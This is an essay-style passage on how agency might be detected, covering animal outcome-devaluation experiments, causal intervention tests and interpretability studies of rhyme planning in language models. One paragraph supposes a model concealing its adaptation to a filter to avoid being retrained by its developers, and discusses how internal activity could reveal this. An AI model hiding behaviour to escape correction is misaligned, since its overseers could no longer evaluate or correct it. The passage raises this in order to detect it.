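Another approach is to look for something that every agent must have. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that outward behaviour is a misleading guide, because very different processes can produce it. They sort systems by how they transform their inputs:

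| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts to the present input and has no memory | On/off thermostat |
| II | Responds to present and past inputs by a fixed rule | Memristor |
| III | Changes its own rule as a result of its activity | Memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

Kagan and colleagues propose that only systems in Class III can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough. For example, the class includes the adjustable memristor, which nobody would call an agent. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received.

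The three examples were simulated, and each one's output was plotted against its input. The thermostat's output depended only on its present input. The ordinary memristor's output also depended on earlier inputs, so its plot formed a loop, which stayed the same with each repetition. The adjustable memristor's loop drifted over time. So a tester could look for Class III in a record of inputs and outputs, even though the classes are about what happens inside the system.

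The classes are hard to apply consistently. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which is usually another name for the same thing, in Class II. They put recurrent neural networks, a type of AI model with a memory, in Class III, although engineers often keep such a network's weights fixed after training. A language model writing a couplet would seem to belong in Class II if fixed weights count as a fixed rule, but in Class III if the text it has already written counts as changing the rule.

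The adjustable memristor has the same problem. Its sensitivity changes according to fixed equations. An engineer could count the sensitivity as part of the rule, which would put the device in Class III, or as part of the memory, which would put it in Class II. The measurements can't determine which is right.

Class III also seems too strict as a condition for choice. A route planner with fixed code compares the routes it finds, even though it never changes its own rule. Changing one's rules may matter more for agency over a long period, when a system has to learn that its actions no longer have the effects it expects.

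### Whether agency depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that difficulties like these are unavoidable. They start from a definition of an agent as something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They claim that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, these choices make up a frame of reference.

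Someone has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, an engineer could draw a language model's boundary around the weights alone, so that the system produces only probabilities, or include the random draw that picks each word, so that it produces a word such as "rabbit".

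Goals depend on a frame because every system behaves as if it had some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with a system being indifferent to everything, since such a system has no reason to prefer one action to another. An observer therefore needs a principle for ruling out silly goals, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help with prediction. Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The two engineers disagreed about which kind of change counts.

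Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That doesn't follow just from agency being relative. A passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion, since everyone who measures it relative to the ground will get the same result. Similarly, two observers who agree on a boundary, a set of goals and the starting odds should calculate the same probability that the triangle is an agent.

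The comparison with speed isn't perfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet for agency. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that there is a choice. But some frames are better than others. "It wants to convince everybody that it is a rock" predicts nothing that we didn't already know, and Dennett made the same point about his lectern. If all frames were equally good, the rock would be as much an agent as the person running for a bus, and the word "agent" would be useless. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, though they leave the question open.

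A sensible check is to vary the choice of boundary, goals and odds and see whether the verdict changes. On almost any reasonable choice, a person running for a bus is an agent and a random-number generator is not. The verdict on a thermostat changes with small differences in these choices, so looking for one true answer is probably a mistake.

Observers testing a language model for agency should at least say which system they mean. The weights, the weights with random sampling, and the weights inside a loop with tools are different systems, and one may be an agent even if another isn't.

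## Tests by intervention: does the selection change when its consequences change?

A rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened the response so much that the sight of the lever is now enough to trigger it. A record of its presses could look the same either way. Psychologists can tell the two apart without examining the rat's brain, by making the food unappealing and seeing whether the rat still presses.

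### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this procedure:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also got a second kind that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and gave the others an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and the experimenters measured how much they pressed.

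The rats that had acquired an aversion to the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the rats that had acquired an aversion to a different food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by making a rat ill after it eats. Sluggishness from illness probably doesn't explain the difference, because later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

The lever had to deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise a rat could have pressed it, tasted a pellet and gradually learned to leave the lever alone, without ever expecting anything. With no pellets, to leave the lever alone the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now disgusting.

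Psychologists call the method outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its present needs. A response that changes with the outcome's value is goal-directed, and one that continues regardless is a habit. A rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it would refuse if somebody offered it. It still selects pressing over not pressing, but the selection no longer depends on evaluating the result, so it isn't a choice.

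A sceptic could say that the box merely reminds the rat of the pellet, and that the memory puts it off its work. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a classic experiment that helps to answer this, in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. The box should remind a rat of both foods, so it can't explain why the rat would cut back on only one action. (Each lever might still bring its own food to mind, which is harder to distinguish from an expectation.)

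### When an action becomes a habit

Rats can lose their sensitivity to the outcome with enough practice. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit. But when Bouton and his colleagues let rats earn food only while a tone was playing, the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

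In that experiment, the rats earned food in only about half of the tones. When the researchers let them earn food in every tone, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Dickinson had proposed a different explanation, that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. Both explanations imply that the same lever press can be either an action or a habit.

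Bouton also reports that a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again. A failed test therefore shows only that the rat is pressing out of habit at that moment, and it may still be able to act for a goal.

Creating habits in people through practice has been much harder. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported a success with 31 people who pressed keys to earn two snacks. After eating one snack until they no longer wanted it, people who had trained for one day pressed less for it, while those who had trained for three days carried on. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by extra training, twice with Tricomi's own task, and failed each time. In one attempt, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each response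 33 times were no more inclined to keep pressing to protect that wrist than students who had practised it twice.

Two other teams also found that extra training had no effect in the snack task. But most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten too much of, so the teams concluded that the task must create habits within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been collecting it for later or pressing keys out of boredom.

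Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they told each of 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. Extra training again made no difference, and this time most students responded as people with a goal would. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the other teams' data and found that people pressed more habitually when the snack had lost less of its appeal. They had not preregistered these last two analyses, but the results fit the simpler explanation well.

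People may still form habits that these tests don't reveal. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very fast but followed their goals when they had more time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that a measurable habit might take weeks or months of repetition. In its experiments, repetition made people report responding more automatically, though it didn't make them less sensitive to the outcome. These reports were related to habitual slips, in which people responded for an outcome that was no longer worth anything.

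### A mouse on ice

Outcome devaluation changes the value of an outcome. An experimenter can also change which action leads to that outcome, and Kenton and colleagues base a definition of agency on both kinds of change. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps a system's situation to an action.

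In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can try to go left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. A mouse that tries to go right can find the cheese in two ways, by getting there when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

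pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. The experimenter can now move the cheese, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips:

| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
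| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse seeking the cheese should switch to the left in the second and third rows. It should go right again in the fourth, because the two changes cancel out. An experimenter who made both changes at once would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that the mouse was indifferent to cheese.

The mouse has to know about the change. It can learn from repeated trials if the experimenter keeps the new arrangement in place throughout. If the experimenter moved the cheese for a single trial without warning, no mouse could adapt.

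Kenton and colleagues draw this situation as a two-layer diagram, which they call a mechanised causal graph. The lower layer shows one trial, with arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to the cheese. The upper layer shows the mechanisms behind those events: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. Arrows run from the ice and the placing of the cheese to the policy, because changing either one changes the policy. Influence in the upper layer therefore runs from the cheese back to the choice, the reverse of the order of events in a trial.

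To find out why the mouse adapts, the experimenter cuts some of the links between its choice, its position and the cheese. If the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care about the ice and stops adapting when the ice changes. This shows that its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. In a second test, a moving floor carries the mouse left or right whatever it tries to do. If the mouse chooses for the sake of the effects, it stops adapting to where the cheese is. A mouse that turns by reflex towards the stronger smell of cheese keeps turning.

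MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't always distinguish an end from a means. A tester can distinguish them by breaking the link between a step and the final outcome, because a system that selects the step only to reach that outcome will then stop selecting it.

The test is easier to pass than outcome devaluation in one respect, because it allows the system to relearn. Imagine a mouse that has no expectations but becomes a little more likely to repeat a turn each time cheese follows it. If the cheese moved to the other side, the mouse would switch after enough trials. Kenton and colleagues measure the policy after any learning has settled, so this mouse would pass. It would probably fail a test like Adams and Dickinson's, which gives the animal no chance to relearn. If agency means choosing actions for their expected consequences, the experimenter should look at what the system does before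 it has experienced the new consequences.

### Finding the agent by experiment

The mouse example starts with a diagram that somebody has already drawn. Kenton and colleagues give two algorithms for working one out from experiments. The first draws the two-layer diagram:

1. Take any two items, which can be events or mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed.
2. Change the first item. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
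3. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions, with the other items held at every combination of settings.
4. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut the later effects of the event that the first mechanism governs. Check that the second mechanism still responds.
5. Then cut the effects of the event that the second mechanism governs, and check that the response disappears.
6. Mark the arrows that pass both checks.

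In the mouse's diagram, the arrow from the cheese's placement to the policy passes both checks. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first, because the mouse ignores the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

The second algorithm identifies the agents. An event is a decision if a marked arrow leads into its mechanism, and an objective if a marked arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and objectives connected by marked arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds one agent, with one decision and cheese as its objective.

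This takes many experiments. The mouse's diagram has only six variables, but even if each had just two settings, testing all 30 ordered pairs under all 16 combinations of the other four would take 480 comparisons. Kenton has suggested grouping variables together when there are too many experiments to run. He expects the grouped test would still show whether any agent is present, but he has no results to confirm it.

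Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover exactly the right decisions, objectives and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and objectives form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Every agent does whatever is best for its objective, in every situation and after every intervention.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order, so it never switches for no reason.
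4. Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of later effects.
5. The experimenter can make any event depend on its causes in any way.

Rats and poets don't satisfy the second assumption, and the fourth presupposes part of what an experimenter wants to find out. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in a world of ideal agents and simple mechanisms. In other cases, Kenton and colleagues say the method can still identify a decision if the system cares enough about an outcome in the diagram and can respond to information about that outcome, but it may also label things as decisions when they aren't.

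When the first assumption fails, the method makes more specific mistakes. It counts a person and a robot working towards a shared objective as one agent. In another example, it misses an agent that can influence its own reward only through how a second agent adapts to the first agent's policy.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. One diagram shows the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The method labels the blueprint as a decision aimed at correct readings. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer itself as the decision. Somebody did decide to make that thermometer, and would have made a different one for a different scale. The experiment has therefore correctly detected an agent, but it can't show that the agent is the thermometer.

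### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat on its own fails the test. If an engineer replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat still closes its switch when the room gets too cold. The room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. The thermostat's sensor registers the falling temperature, but the thermostat has no way to use that evidence to change its rule.

If the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They conclude the same about most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it no longer adapts if its actions start to have different effects. But the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had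 different effects during training, so the process passes the test even though the frozen policy fails.

The combined verdict has practical uses. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content and learns to maximise the clicks that a model of its users predicts. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers built the model from records of past users, the predictions depend on how recommendations affected those users. If people had reacted differently, training would have produced different recommendations. The system, taken together with its training, adapts to its own influence on people. (It is a separate question whether an objective that comes from training belongs to the finished system.)

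The habitual rat resembles a frozen policy, since it presses a lever that no longer delivers food, even though it no longer likes that food. But the rat can still change. If the lever began to deliver the pellets it now dislikes, it would soon stop pressing, because the process that formed its habit is still active.

A language model writing a couplet also seems frozen, because its weights usually stay fixed after training. Yet it can respond to new information within a conversation. If a user mentions that the audience is a group of monks, the model may well write about a habit instead of a rabbit. As with Kagan and colleagues' classes, the verdict depends on what counts as the rule and what counts as its input. The remark about the monks is just more input if the model is a single fixed rule for continuing any text, but it changes the model's policy if that policy is the way it will write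 couplets from now on, given the text so far.

Kenton and colleagues treat a similar case in the second way, though they don't discuss language models. Their case is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which give the most reward. Its code stays the same, but its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, and they count its picks as decisions. By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed weights can adapt within a conversation. This seems the better description, because a fixed rule might also map a person's whole history to her next action, and nobody would conclude from this that people can't adapt.

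A thermostat fails this test. Its switch also depends on an input, but no information it can receive about the switch's effects changes how it uses the switch. A model might adjust its selections in response to some facts about their consequences but not others, so the experimenter has to test the particular consequences of interest. Ryan Carey, commenting on a post by Kenton and colleagues, observed that their definition works well when variables divide neatly into events and mechanisms. The variables don't divide neatly for a model in conversation, because the same sentence can be both an event in the conversation and a change to the rule for everything after it.

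### Changing what a couplet brings about

The same kind of intervention could test the poet and the model. Suppose that both write couplets for visitors to a website. The experimenter supplies the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and both of them usually end the next line with "rabbit". The experimenter then tells them a fact about what will happen to the couplet, but not what to write. The table shows what three sorts of writer would do:

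| What the experimenter tells the writer | Wants visitors to read the couplet | Avoids any word that sounds unwelcome | Takes no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | rabbit | rabbit | rabbit |
| This site deletes couplets that end in "rabbit" | habit | habit | rabbit |
| This site publishes only couplets that end in "habit" | habit | rabbit | rabbit |
| Another site deletes couplets that end in "rabbit" | rabbit | habit | rabbit |
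| This site deletes couplets that end in "rabbit", but will delete all the others tonight as well, unread | rabbit | habit | rabbit |

The fourth row serves the same purpose as Adams and Dickinson's free food. It gives the word "rabbit" the same bad associations without changing what this writer's own line would cause. The last row removes the effects of the choice, as the moving floor did for the mouse, so a writer who wants readers gains nothing by giving up the more natural rhyme.

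Neither writer should see what happens to a couplet until the test is over, because otherwise they could learn by trial and error which words survive. The rat's lever delivered nothing for the same reason. The experimenter can start a new conversation with the model for every trial. The poet will remember earlier trials, so she needs a few dozen different first lines, each with two rhymes that suit it about equally well and a random message.

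Suppose the poet gives up her usual rhyme in 18 of 20 trials when her own site would delete it, and in 2 of 20 when another site would. Her rhymes clearly depend on what she expects to happen to them. If the model switches in 16 of 20 trials in the first condition and 13 of 20 in the second, most of its apparent adaptation is just a reaction to the mention of the word. An observer who tested only the first condition would have found the poet and the model almost equally responsive.

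The experimenter could then test what the poet is adapting for, for example by telling her that the site will publish the couplet on a page nobody can open. If she wants readers, she will stop trying to get past the filter, but if she only wants another publication to her name, she will keep trying.

Speed may matter as well. People forced to answer quickly tend to fall back on habits, so a poet with three seconds to finish the line might write "rabbit" even though she knows the site will delete it. The nearest equivalent for a model might be to ask for the line immediately in some trials and let it write out its reasoning first in others. If the poet or the model avoids "rabbit" only when given time, a quick rhyme is less likely to be a choice than a considered one.

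Even a clear success wouldn't establish that the poet or the model originally chose "rabbit". The message about the filter gives them a reason to think about the ending, and without that message they might have produced the word from memory. The experiment can show that a system is able to choose its rhymes by their consequences, which makes it more plausible that the system did so in similar cases.

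### When the test gives the wrong answer

A writer who keeps "rabbit" may not have understood the news. Such misunderstandings seem to explain many of the apparent habits in the experiments on people, so the experimenter needs to check each writer and not just the average. The simplest check is to ask what will happen to a couplet that ends in "rabbit". The question might prompt the writer to think about the filter, so a human poet should answer it after she has finished writing. The experimenter can ask the model in a copy of the conversation, which leaves the original unchanged.

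A writer may also understand the message and not care. A poet might care more about writing a good line than about having it read. She would weigh both endings and keep "rabbit", so she would look the same as a writer who ignored the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by replacing snacks with money, which they could be more confident people wanted. For couplets, the experimenter could try other consequences, such as telling her that a friend hates rabbits. With enough attempts, one of them will seem to make a difference by chance, so any success needs repeating with new first lines. A failure shows only that the outcome tested doesn't matter to the writer, until the experimenter finds one that does.

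A system can pass an intervention test because its training included the situations being tested. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) compared two artificial agents in a T-shaped maze with a rewarding pill at one end. Agent A had trained in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which end had the pill, while agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like A's, both agents went left in 99.6% of the runs where the pill was on the left. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, B still went left in 99.6% of such runs, but A, which had learned to follow the floor, did so in only 53.6%.

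The intervention revealed something about A that watching it in the original mazes could not have. It is less informative about B, because B had already practised every arrangement in the test. B might expect a reward from the pill, or it might just have learned to walk towards pills. To tell which, the researchers would have to change something that had stayed constant throughout B's training. For instance, they could make the pill harmful and give B some way to find out before it reached one.

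Likewise, a language model trained on thousands of conversations about banned words could learn to avoid whatever a filter bans. It might even handle the message about another site correctly if its training included enough similar examples. The experimenter should therefore invent consequences that are unlikely to appear in any training text and that take a step or two to work out. For example, the site might print each couplet on a card shaped like the animal it mentions, and the machine that cuts out rabbits might be broken. A model that has only memorised how to respond to filters would probably write "rabbit". If a model keeps adapting correctly to new and peculiar arrangements, it has probably learned to work out what its lines will bring about.

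The hardest failure to detect occurs when a system adapts but hides it. Suppose a model has reason to expect its developers to retrain it if it changes its lines to get past a filter. It might keep writing "rabbit" to avoid being retrained. Its line would then depend on an expected consequence, but not the one the experimenter varied, so the result would look like indifference. The experimenter could also vary the other consequence by telling the model that nobody will see which lines it changed. But a system cautious enough to hide its adaptation might not believe this, and neither might a poet who suspected a trick. With the model, the experimenter can at least look for signs of adaptation by checking whether the news about the filter altered its internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" while the line stayed the same.

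## Tests from inside: finding the selection in a language model

To learn whether information about a filter changed a model's activity for "rabbit", an experimenter first has to find that activity. At every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer revises in turn. Artificial neurons do much of this computation, but a single neuron, like a single weight, is involved in many unrelated things.

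### "Rabbit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of Anthropic's work on the carrot couplet, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the model's neurons were hard to interpret, the researchers trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers named features after the kinds of text that activated them, then traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced a particular word.

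A trace like this describes the imitation, which differs from Claude in places. It also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier tokens and not others. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing the matching activity in Claude itself. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The researchers traced Claude's choice of "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", which the model processes as a separate token. The sound of "it" had activated features for rhymes, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise and choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, because it both rhymed and made sense.

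In one test of this hypothesis, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break. In another test, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

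These results are evidence of forward planning, in which the model represents a later word before producing the words that lead to it. There was also evidence of backward planning, in which the planned word shapes the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end.

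The researchers suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which may do more than remove them. Injecting a feature shows what its activity can do when forced on the model, but the model's own activity might be weaker. Still, when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced "habit", which the trace had already identified as the other candidate. A crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce that word by chance.

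Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems, so either Claude doesn't always plan, or the 30 million features didn't include any for the words it planned.

### Information a model has and information it uses

An easier way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model, such as its next rhyme, from the model's internal state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains why a successful probe is weak evidence of planning. If a model always produced the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict its output many steps ahead, but the model wouldn't need to plan anything.

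*Where's the Plan?* studied 14 open models from three families, training probes on 1,000 couplets and testing them on 200 others. In the largest models, probes predicted the rhyme well from the state at the line break, about eight tokens before it. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the next token. In ordinary prose, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. Anyone who relied on probes would conclude that all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

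The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a line that ended in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the internal state at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model finish the couplet. One patched line ended "hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often models switched to the other rhyme when the researchers patched every layer, using five pairs of lines and 20 completions of each:

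| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The results in the middle column are expected, because replacing everything the model has computed about "fright" is almost the same as changing the word. A model that improvised its rhymes would respond to that too. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B passed the harder test in the last column. The Qwen and Llama models had the rhyme in their state at the line break but showed no sign of using it there.

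In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on the state at the rhyme word up to about layer 30, and on the state at the line break in later layers. Five attention heads, the parts of the network that copy information from one token to another, did most of the copying from the rhyme word to the line break. When the researchers patched only what these five heads copied, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they patched the whole state at the best single layer.

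The other models may still plan somewhere else. A model that goes back to the rhyme word whenever it uses the sound does not have to store the sound at the line break.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. (A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) They steered the models by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal state at one token:

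steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for lines with the new rhyme − average state for lines with the old rhyme)

To steer a couplet from "sick" to "pain", for example, the researchers averaged the model's state at the end of 85 lines that rhymed with each word. They subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average and added the result to the state at the end of a new line that rhymed with "sick". Except for a few that were worst at rhyming, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

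Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with the patching results for Gemma-3-27B. Since steering at the last word resembles changing that word, its success doesn't show that a model plans. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested for backward planning:

1. A model writes the second line of a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
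2. The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick".
3. The model completes what is left, with nothing to tell it that this was once a couplet.

If the model had been writing towards a rhyme in "-ick", the remaining words should make such an ending more likely than usual. In all 23 models, they did. This doesn't seem to be because the subject of the first line carried over into the second, as when a poem whose first line ends in "night" goes on to mention light, which it often will. Steering kept the first line the same, and the steered lines led to their new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. For example, Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

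They found something similar in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "an eye" towards "a heart", it became more likely to write "a" before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models, so some planning of this kind probably happens outside poetry too.

### Planning forward but not backward

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reaches a less generous conclusion about five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The paper counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and may later write it as a result. But the model would write "is" next even without that representation, so it hasn't planned backward from "Austin".

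The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if "accountant" is coming. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest usually got "an" right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but they did much better when the researchers multiplied the same kind of feature by five. These models had part of the mechanism for planning, but it was too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

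Couplets were harder. The researchers collected 985 first lines and traced how the models completed them. A larger Qwen-3 model usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" became active and led the model to draw on the end of the first line, where it had stored the rhyme's sound. When the researchers weakened that sound there and strengthened another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This was a fair result, since the models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference, and the researchers count it as forward planning.

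To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the steered model complete each. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when completing that line, but it did equally well with both.

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the two conclusions seem to conflict, but their test is less demanding. A line passes if its remaining words favour the rhyme more than chance would, and two or three words of preparation might be enough. In the other test, the new line must beat the old one while the model is still under pressure to produce the new rhyme, and that pressure could hide a small benefit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports some short-range preparation. In a few of the larger models' couplets, a feature for a particular word, such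 as "night", was active early enough to set up the phrase "in the night". So these models may prepare for a rhyme over a phrase but not over a whole line.

### Small models and a missing plan

*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) describes the most determined attempt to find Claude's kind of planning in small models. It covers four open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, the model had to write the fourth line of a poem after being given the first three. The experimenter injected a word at the line break before the fourth line and collected 8,640 lines over 36 runs.

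The injection strongly affected the next word but lost its influence by the end of the line, where it was meant to change the rhyme. When the experimenter injected "around" and suppressed the poem's own rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around". A typical one was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme.

A careless count would have suggested otherwise. More lines rhymed with "around" after the injection than before it, but some of them simply repeated the word:

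| Lines counted as taking the new rhyme | No injection | Injection and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Any line that rhymes with "around" | 21 | 38 |
| Only lines that end in a different word | 17 | 23 |
| Only lines without "around" anywhere | 17 | 0 |

The experimenter had selected the features in this test by the words they push a model to write, so the test might miss a plan that the model stores in another form. A final test used no features. The experimenter took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and patched the model's whole state at the following line break from one into the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states were measurably different, so the line break contained information about which word had come before it, but the model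 didn't use that information for the rhyme.

### Scale, method and null results

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably at least a hundred times larger than the models in the September study, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. Patching at the line break failed in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma-3-12B but worked in Gemma-3-27B, and larger Qwen-3 models were better at planning.

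But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the line break. Gemma2 9B does use it, although it is smaller than Gemma-3-12B. A model's design or training must also matter, and nobody has yet identified what the Gemma models that use the line break have in common.

Methods also differ in what they can find. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced backward to what had produced its last word, while the September study started from features that make particular words more likely. On one small model, injecting a different feature changed the measured effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Even with the larger effect, the injected word's probability was below 1%.

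Tools for finding planning in a model can easily mislead. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported finding a planning site like Claude's in two small models. In July he added a correction. His interventions had worked at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break, and intervening at that token would also affect a model that improvised. He had also concluded that only features like Anthropic's could reveal planning, because six other methods had failed. He has since limited that claim to the methods he tried, citing Maar and colleagues, who steered rhymes without such features. In the correction, he also withdrew an analysis in which some rhyme features had seemed active, because his software had been reading the wrong point in the network. At the correct point, the activity was zero.

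*Planning or Improvisation?* concludes that planning at the line break was "not recovered", but doesn't call it refuted. An earlier version had claimed that the small models improvise, and reviewers objected that this was an inference from absence. The caution is sensible, because an experiment can rule out only what it would have detected. The patching test could have detected a switch in about 1.4% of lines, so it gives good evidence that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, at least in poems like the ones tested. It doesn't rule out a plan stored at another token, and it tells us very little about Claude. Anthropic claimed that Claude plans some of its couplets. Only further experiments on Claude could refute that, and outsiders can't run them because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

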